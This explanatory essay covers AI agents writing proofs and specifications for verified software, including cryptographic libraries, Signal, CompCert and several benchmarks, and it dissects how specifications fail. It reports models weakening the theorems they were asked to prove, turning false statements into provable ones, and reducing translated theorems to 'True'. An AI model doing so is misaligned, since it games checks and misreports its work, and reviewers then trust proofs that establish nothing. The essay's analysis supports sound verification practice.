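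One AlgoVeri task shows what a proof can add to tests. The task is to implement the push–relabel algorithm, which computes the largest possible flow through a network. Two of the models wrote the textbook version, which passed every test written by another copy of the same model. The proof then got stuck, and a prover found a network on which the code violated its specification. The specification treats a connection listed twice differently from the textbook, so the standard algorithm gives results on such networks that are wrong under the specification. One of the models repaired the code and proved the new version. Li and colleagues call this a bug in the code, which is fair under the benchmark's rules. But a reader who trusts the textbook might blame the specification, and the proof cannot establish which is at fault.

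The VeriSoftBench result comes from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026). Lwin ran 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which include work on compilers, type systems and circuit libraries. Claude Code and Codex solved 93 to 100 of them with no special tools, for between $68 and $157 in total, or roughly one dollar per task. In Lwin's own framework, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 for $62. The configurations that solved all 100 tasks solved between 88 and 96 under a stricter rule about what a proof may assume. In these runs, the program around the model mattered more than the choice of model. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks under Codex and 67 under OpenCode, another coding agent.

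All of these benchmarks give the model a finished specification, and most require very little code. The proof obligations in NTP4VC and VeriSoftBench also come from projects that people had already organised to make the proofs work, which is much of the difficulty of verification. Tan's Dalek-Bench is closer to a real project. Its Lean tasks come from an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. As of May 2026, Tan called his preliminary results weak. Evidence of what agents can do at that scale has to come from the large projects.

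### Proofs about code that people wrote

In most of the well-known projects of 2026, agents tried to prove properties of code that people had already written. These projects show how well agents can prove things, but little about how safe the agents' own code is.

At the start of 2026, AI provers gave modest help with verification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) worked on cryptographic code for zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party check a computation without repeating it. In February, an AI prover called Aleph proved two of their theorems, each establishing that the result of a short scheduling function stays within a limit. In their wider experiments, AI provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well, but people still had to find the loop invariants, choose the right algebraic lemmas and decide what to assume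 about outside code. Klaus and colleagues stress that their sample was small.

By September, agents were writing the loop invariants too. The SymCrypt project at Microsoft, which supplied the `reduce` example, took each algorithm through four stages:

1. People and agents translated the official standard into Lean, as nearly line by line as they could.
2. Agents surveyed the Rust code, its tests and its translation into Lean.
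3. Agents wrote a theorem for every Rust function, with loop invariants but no proofs yet, and people reviewed the theorems about the public functions.
4. Agents wrote the proofs. At this stage they could not change the specification, the axioms or the code without a person's approval.

For ML-KEM, the core of the specification is 308 lines of Lean, the Rust code is 2,349 lines and the proofs are 25,389 lines. People have to read the 308 lines and the main theorems closely, but the Lean kernel can check the proofs. Across all algorithms, Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust with 237,160 lines of Lean. About 125,000 of those Lean lines are proofs in the narrow sense, or 7.5 per line of Rust, so the proofs have not become shorter even though people no longer have to write them.

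Ho and colleagues estimate the cost of verifying code from scratch at a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, the whole body of code would cost about $50,000. That rate is about a hundredth of seL4's cost per line, on the salary assumed above, but the comparison is loose. The estimate appears to cover the agents' work but not that of the people who reviewed specifications and spent years building the tools. Pointer-heavy kernel code in C is also harder to reason about than cryptographic code in Rust. Ho and colleagues decline to quantify the gain in productivity because both the tools and the models kept changing while they worked.

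Verifying one layer of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform that speeds up its polynomial arithmetic, initially took about six months. An agent can now formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The models are still improving. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was the only one of three models to finish all seven within single sessions, and it was 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8.

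The work also revealed bugs. One routine in SHA-3, a hash function, returns its result in pieces. If a call began partway through a 64-bit word, the routine wrote the next words at the start of the output, overwriting bytes it had just produced. The agent could not finish the proof for that case, so it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The SymCrypt team had independently found the same bug by differential testing, which compares the outputs of different implementations. An outside audit also found the wrong assertion in ML-KEM described in the first section.

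Another bug was in code for FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. A function compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It collects every bit in which any pair of elements differs into one 16-bit number, `diff`. Then it subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifts right by 8 and keeps the lowest 8 bits:

- If the arrays are equal, `diff` is 0. The subtraction wraps around to 2^32 − 1, whose bits are all ones, and the result is 255, as it should be.
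- If they differ only in the lowest bit of one element, `diff` is 1. Subtracting 1 gives 0, and the result is 0, also correct.
- If they differ in every bit position somewhere, `diff` is 65,535. Subtracting 1 gives 65,534, shifting by 8 gives 255, and the function reports that the arrays are equal.

The function could treat two arrays with nothing in common as equal, yet a test that changed a single low bit would still pass. The shift should have been by 16, which turns 65,534 into 0. FrodoKEM uses this comparison to detect invalid ciphertexts, so the fault meant it could return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the message. After the fix, Lean proved the function correct automatically.

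Other methods also found two of these three faults, so proof may have added less here than it appears from the list. But differential testing and audits would not have ruled out further faults of this kind.

Another group spent even less. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which starts from the preconditions and postconditions of a library's public functions and writes the specifications and proofs for the internal code in Verus. It produced a new proof of curve25519-dalek and the first verification of `chacha20`, an encryption routine in the RustCrypto libraries, without changing the executable code of either. This took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees. People had supplied the public specifications and a library of trusted facts, so the fees cover only the proof search and the internal specifications.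 The result is still striking because Tan's results on the same elliptic-curve library were weak only three months earlier, although the two used different proof languages and probably very different models.

### Signal's compiled library

Google DeepMind presented the largest of these projects on 10 November 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, verified the core of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption in the Signal messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps. Agents first wrote Lean definitions of what each ARM processor instruction does and of how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. They then specified the protocol and wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind it. Another 5.3 million lines connect the protocol to the program, instruction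 by instruction. The proof covers the compiled binary rather than the source code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. Working from the binary probably accounts for much of the proof's length.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and agents marked about 1% of the code base as needing a second look by a person. The proofs concern secrecy, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. The whole process took four weeks, and two of the DeepMind researchers call it the first formal verification, with or without AI, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this. Four weeks is calendar time, though, and leaves open how many people worked on it and how much computing they used. (Tom's Hardware sets it against "twenty years" for seL4, but those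 were person-years.)

The researchers also put two old, fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the faulty version insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which could simply mean that the prover was not good enough. It also shows that the specifications are strong enough to exclude those two bugs. It is harder to tell how many other bugs they would exclude, because the researchers chose bugs that people already understood.

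The result is narrower than Tom's Hardware's description of this kind of software as "bulletproof" suggests. As Libnanews' *Signal* points out, the theorem does not cover every Signal app or phone, and it is meaningful only if about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, three times the length of the seL4 kernel, are correct. The proof also assumes, rather than proves, what the low-level cryptographic routines do. The SymCrypt and CryptoProver projects verified routines of this kind, so it might be possible to combine the results. But CryptoProver's proof is about Rust source code and uses Verus, while DeepMind's is about ARM machine code and uses Lean, so someone would first have to connect the two.

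### Code that agents wrote

There is less evidence about code that agents wrote themselves. Of the 16,680 verified lines in SymCrypt, about 7,300 are for SHA-3, ML-KEM and AES, another 7,400 are experimental and not part of the distributed library, and the rest model processor instructions. An agent wrote 3,352 of the experimental lines, an implementation of the signature scheme ML-DSA, by following the official standard, Microsoft's existing C version and the related Rust code for ML-KEM. The result passes SymCrypt's tests and checks signatures more than twice as fast as the C code, but Ho and colleagues do not claim it is ready for production.

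*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much bigger body of agent-written code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic algorithms, several programs for encrypted connections, a certificate authority and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later.

The agent wrote the tests, the specifications and the code, then ran GNATprove, a tool that generates proof obligations and passes them to SMT solvers. When an obligation remained unproved, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing precondition, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver, and it tried the easiest fixes first. The solvers couldn't prove two facts about bits and bytes, so the agent proved them in Isabelle. Philipp chose between alternatives, gave strategic hints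 and reviewed the specifications, but he wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. These totals can mislead, because proving that code does the right thing generates far more obligations per line than proving that it does not crash. One module, a hash map of 1,800 lines that a person wrote, has 5,039 obligations because it comes with a full specification of what it should do. The chat client and its TLS code (TLS secures web connections) have only 3,496 obligations in 15,000 lines.

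For most modules, GNATprove proved only that they do not crash. Besides the hash map, it proved functional correctness for two families of hash functions, the AES cipher, an elliptic-curve key exchange and the certificate authority's parsing code. For the post-quantum algorithms and the programs that handle encrypted connections, it proved mainly the absence of run-time errors. The program for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, derived its keys incorrectly even though GNATprove proved every obligation.

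ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp says that verifying code this way now takes 20 to 40 times less human time than doing it by hand. The upper figure comes from one comparison, in which a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar FrodoKEM implementation and proof, while supervising the agent took about six hours. Including the time spent on review and on writing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It also concerns a proof that the code has no run-time errors, so it doesn't show how much work proving functional correctness would have taken.

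### Porting and improving a verified compiler

CompCert4Lean is harder to classify because agents wrote it but had a finished compiler and its proofs to follow. One expert directed a large number of agents, which translated version 3.17 of the CompCert compiler and its proofs from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks.

The order of work mattered because an error in a shared definition can spoil the proofs that many other agents build on it. Agents therefore translated all the definitions and theorem statements first, and other agents checked the translations against the originals. The first audit found 1,091 theorems that the translation had reduced to the statement "True", which is trivial to prove. The agents began on the 4,908 recorded obligations only after repairs. Automatic proving closed all but 471, and the expert then set agents to work on the remaining files one at a time. Wang and colleagues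 counted 1,071 messages from people to the agents. Almost nine in ten were about organising the work, and only three messages gave technical direction.

The port grew from 149,038 lines of Rocq to 391,963 lines of Lean. On more than 18,000 test programs, the old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code at each of nine stages. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), mostly from rereading the same context. Wang and colleagues don't give a dollar cost, but at the average price per token that Lwin paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be roughly $60,000. The true figure may well be higher, because a newer model did part of the work and about 3,000 sessions have no usage records. It isn't directly comparable to the three person-years spent on the original, because the original's developers had to discover the proofs themselves.

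The agents' work on the finished compiler is more relevant to the question of agent-written code. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active work on each of the two versions to make compiled programs run faster while keeping the correctness theorem intact. On 29 small tests, programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert, and programs compiled with the improved Rocq version ran 2.3% faster. Each version had only one run and the starting points differed slightly, so this is weak evidence that Lean suits agents better.

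The method worked in both languages. An agent wrote new optimisations for a compiler, a kind of code where mistakes are easy to make and hard to find, and a change counted only if the theorem still held. Nobody had to write a new specification, because the requirement that "the output behaves as the source program allows" is the same for every optimisation. This is close to the best case for verifying agent-written code, since the specification stays the same even as the code changes every hour.

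### Why cryptography dominates

Nearly all of this work concerns cryptography or encrypted communication, which makes up a tiny part of the world's software. One reason is that cryptographic algorithms often already have a specification. NIST's ML-KEM standard, for example, includes pseudocode that a team can copy into Lean almost symbol by symbol. Official test vectors (inputs with their correct outputs) then help catch copying mistakes. Most programs have no such document, and the people who ordered them may not agree on what it should contain.

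Cryptographic code also suits the tools because it is mostly arithmetic on fixed-size arrays and has little contact with the outside world. Aeneas, the translator behind the SymCrypt proofs, does not support programs that do several things at once, and it handles only a little of the low-level Rust that bypasses the compiler's safety checks. Ho and colleagues left SymCrypt's interface to C code unverified. Web services and phone apps consist largely of code that such tools do not cover.

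The cost of a proof is also easier to justify for cryptography. Sun and colleagues cite an estimated 218 million downloads of Signal, so a proof about its cryptography that costs a few thousand dollars comes to almost nothing per user. Cryptographic standards rarely change, so a proof stays useful for years, whereas an ordinary business program may change several times a day.

Having a specification is probably the most important of these, because the successes outside cryptography all had one. CompCert rests on a formal definition of C that experts wrote long before AI agents existed. Slides by the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe another example. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore formalised and verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that checks that references to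 data are safe to use. With Claude's help, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof ideas. Here too, the property to be proved was clear from the start, at least to an expert.

GNATprove could prove that the input form in Philipp's chat client never overflows or reads out of bounds. No proof obligation expresses whether the interface runs smoothly and looks acceptable, so somebody had to use the client to check.

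## Whether the specification says what was meant

Where someone supplies a specification, proofs have become easy to produce, so more now depends on whether the specification is right. According to Tom's Hardware, the AlphaProof Code team put most of its effort on Signal into specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

A specification is an attempt to state in a formal language what the person ordering a program wants it to do. No proof can show that the specification matches that intent, because a proof connects formal statements and the intent is not a formal statement. People can only collect evidence of a match, and some kinds of evidence are much better than others.

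### Four kinds of fault

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output is ordered, meaning that no number in it is larger than the next one. An agent could submit this:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that no two numbers in the output be out of order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules this out, but the function could then return a list of zeros. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, the function could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The specification must also require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

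The original postcondition was *incomplete*. It covered only part of what the user wanted. "The program no longer crashes" is incomplete in the same way, as a test of AI-written security patches shows. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers gave coding agents 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in PHP, a good patch corrected the logic, while a bad one raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke legitimate calls. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, and it might be possible to prove that the program never crashes with either one.

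A *wrong* specification requires something the user did not want, such as sorting from largest to smallest when the user wanted the smallest first. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a case in libcrux, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Signal. Part of the library's formal specification of ML-KEM has reportedly computed a different function from the one in the NIST standard since its first version in August 2024. The build settings made the proof tool accept the module without a proof, so the tool never compared the code with the faulty specification. The project's status page nevertheless listed "yes" in every column for the module. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, so this is one side's account.

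A *vacuous* specification has a precondition that no input meets or a postcondition that every output meets. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated theorem applies to no numbers and Lean will accept a proof of it. The theorems that agents reduced to "True" while porting CompCert were vacuous in the second way, because everything meets "True".

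A specification of *partial correctness* requires only that the result is right if the program finishes. For some programs this is nearly vacuous, because a program that loops forever meets any such specification. The problem arose in practice with ML-KEM, which fills an array with random numbers below 3329 by drawing 12-bit numbers and discarding those that are too large. The standard sets no obvious limit on the number of draws. Ho and colleagues could have settled for partial correctness for this loop and everything built on it, but they had an agent prove that the loop always ends. The agent wrote the proof in less than an hour, in 1,400 lines of Lean.

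Verifying a program usually exposes a precondition that no input can meet, because the verifier has to prove that every call to the function meets it and cannot. The outermost function has no verified caller, so someone should produce at least one input that meets its precondition.

The last kind of fault is a specification *copied from the code* it is meant to check. Suppose an agent reads the version of `reduce` with the wrong constant and specifies, based on what the code does, that the result equals x − ((x · 1,290,167) >> 32) · Q. This would be easy to prove in Lean, but the function would still return 3329 for 3329. Such a theorem can catch accidental changes later, but it cannot reveal a bug already in the code.

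An Anthropic experiment on 21 known logic bugs from projects such as SQLite, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), gives some idea of how much intent a model can recover from code alone. When Claude Mythos 5 had to infer from the source which rules the code should obey, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs of correctness. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. Part of the improvement must come from the hint, since a rule that the code breaks also indicates where to look. Still, a specification inferred from faulty code will probably miss much of what the developers intended.

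Deriving a model from a program's behaviour does no harm if the properties it is checked against come from elsewhere. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, had no existing model of WhatsApp Web's encryption, so they built one from recordings of the running app. They then used Tamarin, a tool for analysing protocols, to prove that the model authenticates the two parties and keeps their first shared key secret. They did not take these security properties from the app's behaviour.

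### Two bugs that the proofs missed

Philipp's collection of agent-written security software contains two bugs that got past every proof obligation. One was in the program for SSH, the remote login protocol. The two computers first agree on a secret K and compute a hash H that identifies their exchange. They then derive several keys by hashing K and H together with a session identifier and a letter X, which is different for each key. The standard and the agent's code put these in different orders:

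```
standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

GNATprove proved every obligation, but these concerned overflows, array bounds and uninitialised data, which swapping two fields does not affect. The handshake with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, also succeeded, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend only on H. The first encrypted packet then failed because the two sides had derived different keys.

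If the same agent had also written the server, both sides might well have made the same swap and communicated normally. A proof of secrecy would probably not have found the bug either, since the keys still depend on the secret K. Philipp classes the bug as a failure to conform to the standard and argues that only a machine-readable standard would have turned it into an obligation that GNATprove could not prove.

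The other bug was in FrodoKEM's encoder, which spreads a message over 64 numbers. The message has 128, 192 or 256 bits, depending on the parameter set, so each number must hold two, three or four bits. The agent's encoder always used two. This is correct for the smallest set, and the code passed the official test vectors for that set. For the largest set, two bits per number leaves room for only half the message. Only the test vectors for the larger sets exposed the error.

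For FrodoKEM, GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors, so the formal specification was incomplete and the misreading was in the code. Philipp instead presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The distinction matters less than it seems, because if the agent had written a postcondition for the encoder from the same misreading, GNATprove would have proved that too.

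The key derivation and the number of bits per coefficient can each be formalised in one line. Nobody had written either property down, and the tools could not report that they were missing.

### Ways to check a specification

Specifications are easiest to check when they closely follow a published standard. Ho and colleagues kept their Lean specifications close enough to the standards that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. If the standard uses a loop where a simpler expression would do, the specification keeps the loop, and a separate theorem proves the simpler version equivalent. They also wrote the specifications without reference to the Rust code, which guards against copying its mistakes. A reviewer comparing the two lines of SSH key derivation in this way would have a good chance of noticing the swap. However, an exact copy also reproduces any errors in the standard. The AlphaProof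 Code researchers found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature", which suggests that published descriptions are not always precise enough to copy.

Running the specification is another check. Lean specifications can be executable, though much slower than the real code. Ho and colleagues ran theirs on the official test vectors, which come from outside the project and so are unlikely to reflect the agent's misreading. The vectors cover only certain inputs, though, and the FrodoKEM encoder shows that a tester needs vectors for every parameter set.

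One can also prove that the specification has properties its authors would expect. For example, Ho and colleagues proved that the number-theoretic transform in ML-KEM's standard computes the intended mathematical operation, and that decryption fails no more often than the standard claims. Such proofs can reveal errors in the standard itself, which copying the standard cannot. But each property is also a specification and can be too weak. For example, a cipher that leaves the message unchanged satisfies the requirement that decryption undo encryption.

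One can test whether a specification is too weak by trying it on code known to be bad. For example, the version of `reduce` with R rounded down meets the postcondition "r is below 2Q", so that postcondition is too weak. A tool can produce many such versions, called *mutants*, by making small changes to the code. Some mutants will pass because the change is harmless. For instance, `reduce` still gives the right answer for every x below 2Q when R is 1,290,169, one more than it should be. Someone therefore has to decide whether the change matters in each mutant that passes. Where possible, the prover should prove a mutant wrong, as DeepMind's system did with the two old Signal bugs, rather than just fail to prove it right.

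A second specification, written independently, can expose a misreading in the first. OpenSSH in effect served as Philipp's second specification, because its developers had written their own program from the same standard. Philipp suggests having several agents derive code and tests separately from one standard, an old technique called N-version programming that used to be too expensive. If two agents each independently misread a given clause one time in 20, both would misread it only one time in 400. But their errors may not be independent, because two models trained on much the same text may misread the same ambiguous clause. Philipp notes that cheap agents would at least make it possible to measure how often this happens.

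FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype that proves which language model produced a given reply, has a fast proof checker written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. The two agreed on every test proof, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). But the developers do not promise that their paper, their Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and they say someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

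For a system already in use, one can compare the formal model with what the system does. Said and Morio recorded the network messages and cryptographic operations of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web, and a monitor reported any step that their models did not allow. The monitor detected faults they had deliberately introduced, and also revealed undocumented differences between Signal's library and WhatsApp's version of it. Said and Morio had to add details that earlier models had left out, such as how the app derives its cipher keys. The method covers only behaviour that occurs during recording, and a disagreement between the model and the app does not show which is at fault.

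All of these checks still leave work for a human reviewer. Ho and colleagues found that models sometimes weaken the theorem they are supposed to prove, and therefore consider careful human review of the theorem statements essential.

### What review costs

The specifications for SymCrypt have 2,827 core lines, compared with 16,680 lines of Rust. If a reviewer can check 100 lines of either in an hour, the specifications take about 28 hours and the Rust code about 167. The reviewer also needs the standards, which run to 25,729 lines of text, but so would anyone who reviewed the Rust code for correctness. The saving varies a lot between components, as these figures from Ho and colleagues show:

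| Component | Core specification (lines) | Rust (lines) | Rust lines per specification line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES and AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 15.6 |
| SHA-3 | 140 | 1,741 | 12.4 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 7.6 |
| ML-DSA | 500 | 3,352 | 6.7 |
| FrodoKEM | 347 | 1,337 | 3.9 |
| HPKE | 502 | 1,082 | 2.2 |
| HMAC and HKDF | 195 | 371 | 1.9 |

AES has a short definition and a lot of code written for speed on particular processors, so a reviewer has much less to read in the specification than in the code. HPKE, an encryption scheme, mostly connects other algorithms, and its specification is nearly half as long as its code. Ordinary business software also consists largely of connections between existing parts. If a full specification of that software is similarly long relative to the code, it would save reviewers much less reading than the SymCrypt average suggests.

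Business software also has no standard specification to copy. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* calls systems that are naturally easy to specify, such as compilers and microkernels, "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche", and says the problem elsewhere is that too many specifications exist. Suppose an online shop lets customers return goods "within 30 days". A customer orders on 1 March, receives the goods on 6 March and asks for a refund on 3 April, which is 33 days after the order and 28 days after delivery. The shop's managers may never have decided which date starts the 30 days. A program that refuses the refund and one that grants it can each be proven correct against a different reading of the rule.

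The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) makes a similar point about social media services, where the line between correct and incorrect is less clear than in mathematics. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

A partial specification is often the best available. The shop could require that no refund exceeds what the customer paid and that nobody gets two refunds for the same item. A program that never refunds anyone would satisfy both rules, but they are short enough for a manager to check in plain language, and they rule out some expensive mistakes.

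Existing tests are another source of partial specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points do not crash under stated conditions, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (2026). This method avoids having to ask anyone for specifications, but a guarantee against crashes does not establish that a library's output is right. The Northwestern results show how much such a guarantee can leave out.

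### From plain language to a formal specification

If people will not write specifications, models might write them from ordinary descriptions. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan call getting formal specifications from ambiguous natural language "the key challenge". Models have made it easy to produce something that compiles.

Tolmach and Klaus collect results from 2026 showing that successful compilation does not reliably show that a statement means what was intended. In one study, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, nearly a third of those that compiled meant something else. In another study, on Verus, model-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected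 right ones. Other models judging the specifications missed a quarter of these failures, so having one model check another's specification helps but is far from enough.

On SysMoBench, which tests AI-written specifications of real distributed systems, frontier models scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked for a specification of Etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm. In a specification of ZooKeeper, another distributed system, a model stored votes in a set where the real code uses a map. If a server changes its vote from A to B, the map keeps only B, but the set keeps both, so the specification can count a vote that the server has withdrawn. A valid proof about such a specification may tell us little about ZooKeeper.

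The 3^x example comes from FaithformBench, which tests whether models translate false statements faithfully or quietly turn them into something provable. Every specially trained translation model it tested sometimes turned false statements into provable ones. The models that were best at translating true statements did this most often, so a benchmark of only true statements could rank models in nearly the reverse order of how faithfully they translate false ones.

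*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* reports that models tend to write down obvious properties and miss those that fail only because of concurrency or events several steps apart. Formal methods are most useful for the properties they miss, since people find these hard to check by reading or testing.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that models need expert help, though the figures come from other researchers. The figures may also soon be out of date. In Anthropic's bug experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug without being told the rules, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the increase may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Better models should make fewer mistakes like the ZooKeeper one. They still won't be able to find the shop's refund rule in a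 document if nobody settled it, although a good model could notice the ambiguity and ask.

### Is a short specification enough protection?

According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes specifications. The optimistic view is that people can review an AI-written specification because it is much shorter than the code. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, though he accepts that reading and writing specifications takes expertise.

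For SymCrypt, the optimistic view seems right. A reviewer learns more about whether the code is correct by comparing the ML-KEM specification with the standard than by spending the same time on the Rust code. Reviewers who have no specification also have to compare the code with an unwritten intent, and they have more to read.

But the argument depends on the specification being short and on a competent person reading it. The specification and machine description behind the Signal proof have about 26,000 lines, more than all of SymCrypt's verified Rust. Short specifications can also mislead. The theorem about 3^x is a single line, and its fault is one symbol, the ℕ that makes x a natural number. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues more generally that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code, and that people enthusiastic about AI and verification often overlook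 this.

Testing therefore remains useful after a proof. Inc. Russia also quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, whose firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by running its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but Philipp's experience with SSH and FrodoKEM supports the same conclusion.

Andronick and Klein's warning applies most clearly when one agent writes the code, the specification and the tests, because the same misreading can then appear in all three and go undetected. Philipp did not separately audit the tests his agents generated, and relied on independent programs such as OpenSSH to catch shared mistakes. Most business software has no such program to test against.

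## What a proof rests on, and how false proofs get accepted

A good specification and a finished proof do not establish the last two of the four premises: that the checker accepts only valid proofs, and that the program that runs is the one that was proved. Both depend on the *trusted base*, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for it to hold of the running program. The larger the trusted base, the more places a fault can make a proven program misbehave.

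### From the theorem to the processor

The seven-line theorem about `reduce` describes a function in Lean, but customers run a handful of processor instructions. Several layers of software lie between the two. The table lists these layers and what Ho and colleagues use or assume at each one for SymCrypt.

| Layer | What it has to get right | In the SymCrypt proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Reject every invalid proof | Lean's kernel |
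| Solver | Report "no counterexample" only when there is none | `bv_decide` and `native_decide`, two tactics that rely on compiled code |
| Translator | Give the Lean function the same meaning as the Rust function | Charon and Aeneas |
| Axioms for libraries | Describe code that the translator does not cover | Hand-written descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions |
| Compiler | Keep the program's meaning in machine code | The Rust compiler, for two families of processors |
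| Runtime and operating system | Supply memory and input as promised | An assumption that the platform meets the compiler's expectations |
| Processor | Execute each instruction as its manual describes | The same assumption |

Most of the 237,160 lines of Lean are not on this list, because the kernel checks the proofs, the loop invariants and the theorems about internal functions.

A fault in a trusted layer is dangerous when it makes the Lean version of the code better than the Rust version. If the Rust code contained the wrong constant, 1,290,167, and Aeneas changed it to 1,290,168, Lean would accept a valid proof, but the program would still return 3329 for 3329. If Aeneas instead turned the shift by 32 bits in `reduce` into a shift by 31, the fault would do no harm, because the Lean function would be wrong, the proof would fail, and someone would investigate.

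The hand-written axioms carry a similar risk. Fast cryptographic code uses *intrinsics*, functions that the compiler turns into specific processor instructions. Aeneas has no Rust source to translate for these, so Ho and colleagues transcribed their behaviour from the manufacturers' reference documents. In the dispute over libcrux, Symbolic Software (2026) quotes the library's developers as saying that one acknowledged fault was in "a fallback implementation for a platform-specific intrinsic" and another was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. By that description, both faults were at the edge of what the proofs covered.

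The compiler is the largest single item on the list, and there are two ways to remove it. One is to use a compiler proved correct, such as CompCert. The other is to prove the theorem about the compiled binary, as DeepMind did for Signal's library. Proving the binary adds to the trusted base a description of what each ARM instruction does and of how Linux handles memory and system calls. A proof that follows the binary instruction by instruction also needs at least some repair whenever the instructions change, whereas a proof about source code needs no changes for a new compiler version.

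Philipp's agents wrote SPARK code that GCC compiled, and GCC has no correctness proof. Philipp notes that a fault in GCC's code generation would invalidate the guarantee even if it holds for the source code.

Timing is another reason to check the binary. A compiler may speed up constant-time code by adding a branch that depends on a secret, since the results stay the same. The SymCrypt proofs do not cover timing. Microsoft looks for leaks by fuzzing and analysing the compiled x86-64 code, which Ho and colleagues describe as informal protection. Philipp used two testing tools for the same purpose and also says that a passing test is not a proof.

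### Bugs in kernels and solvers

A kernel is *unsound* if it accepts a proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such proof is enough to prove any other false statement. For example, if the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 3329 gives 0 = 3329, which can be used to "prove" that the faulty version of `reduce` is correct.

Soundness bugs in kernels long seemed unlikely because kernels are small and experts have examined them for years, but AI models have become good at finding them. In March 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

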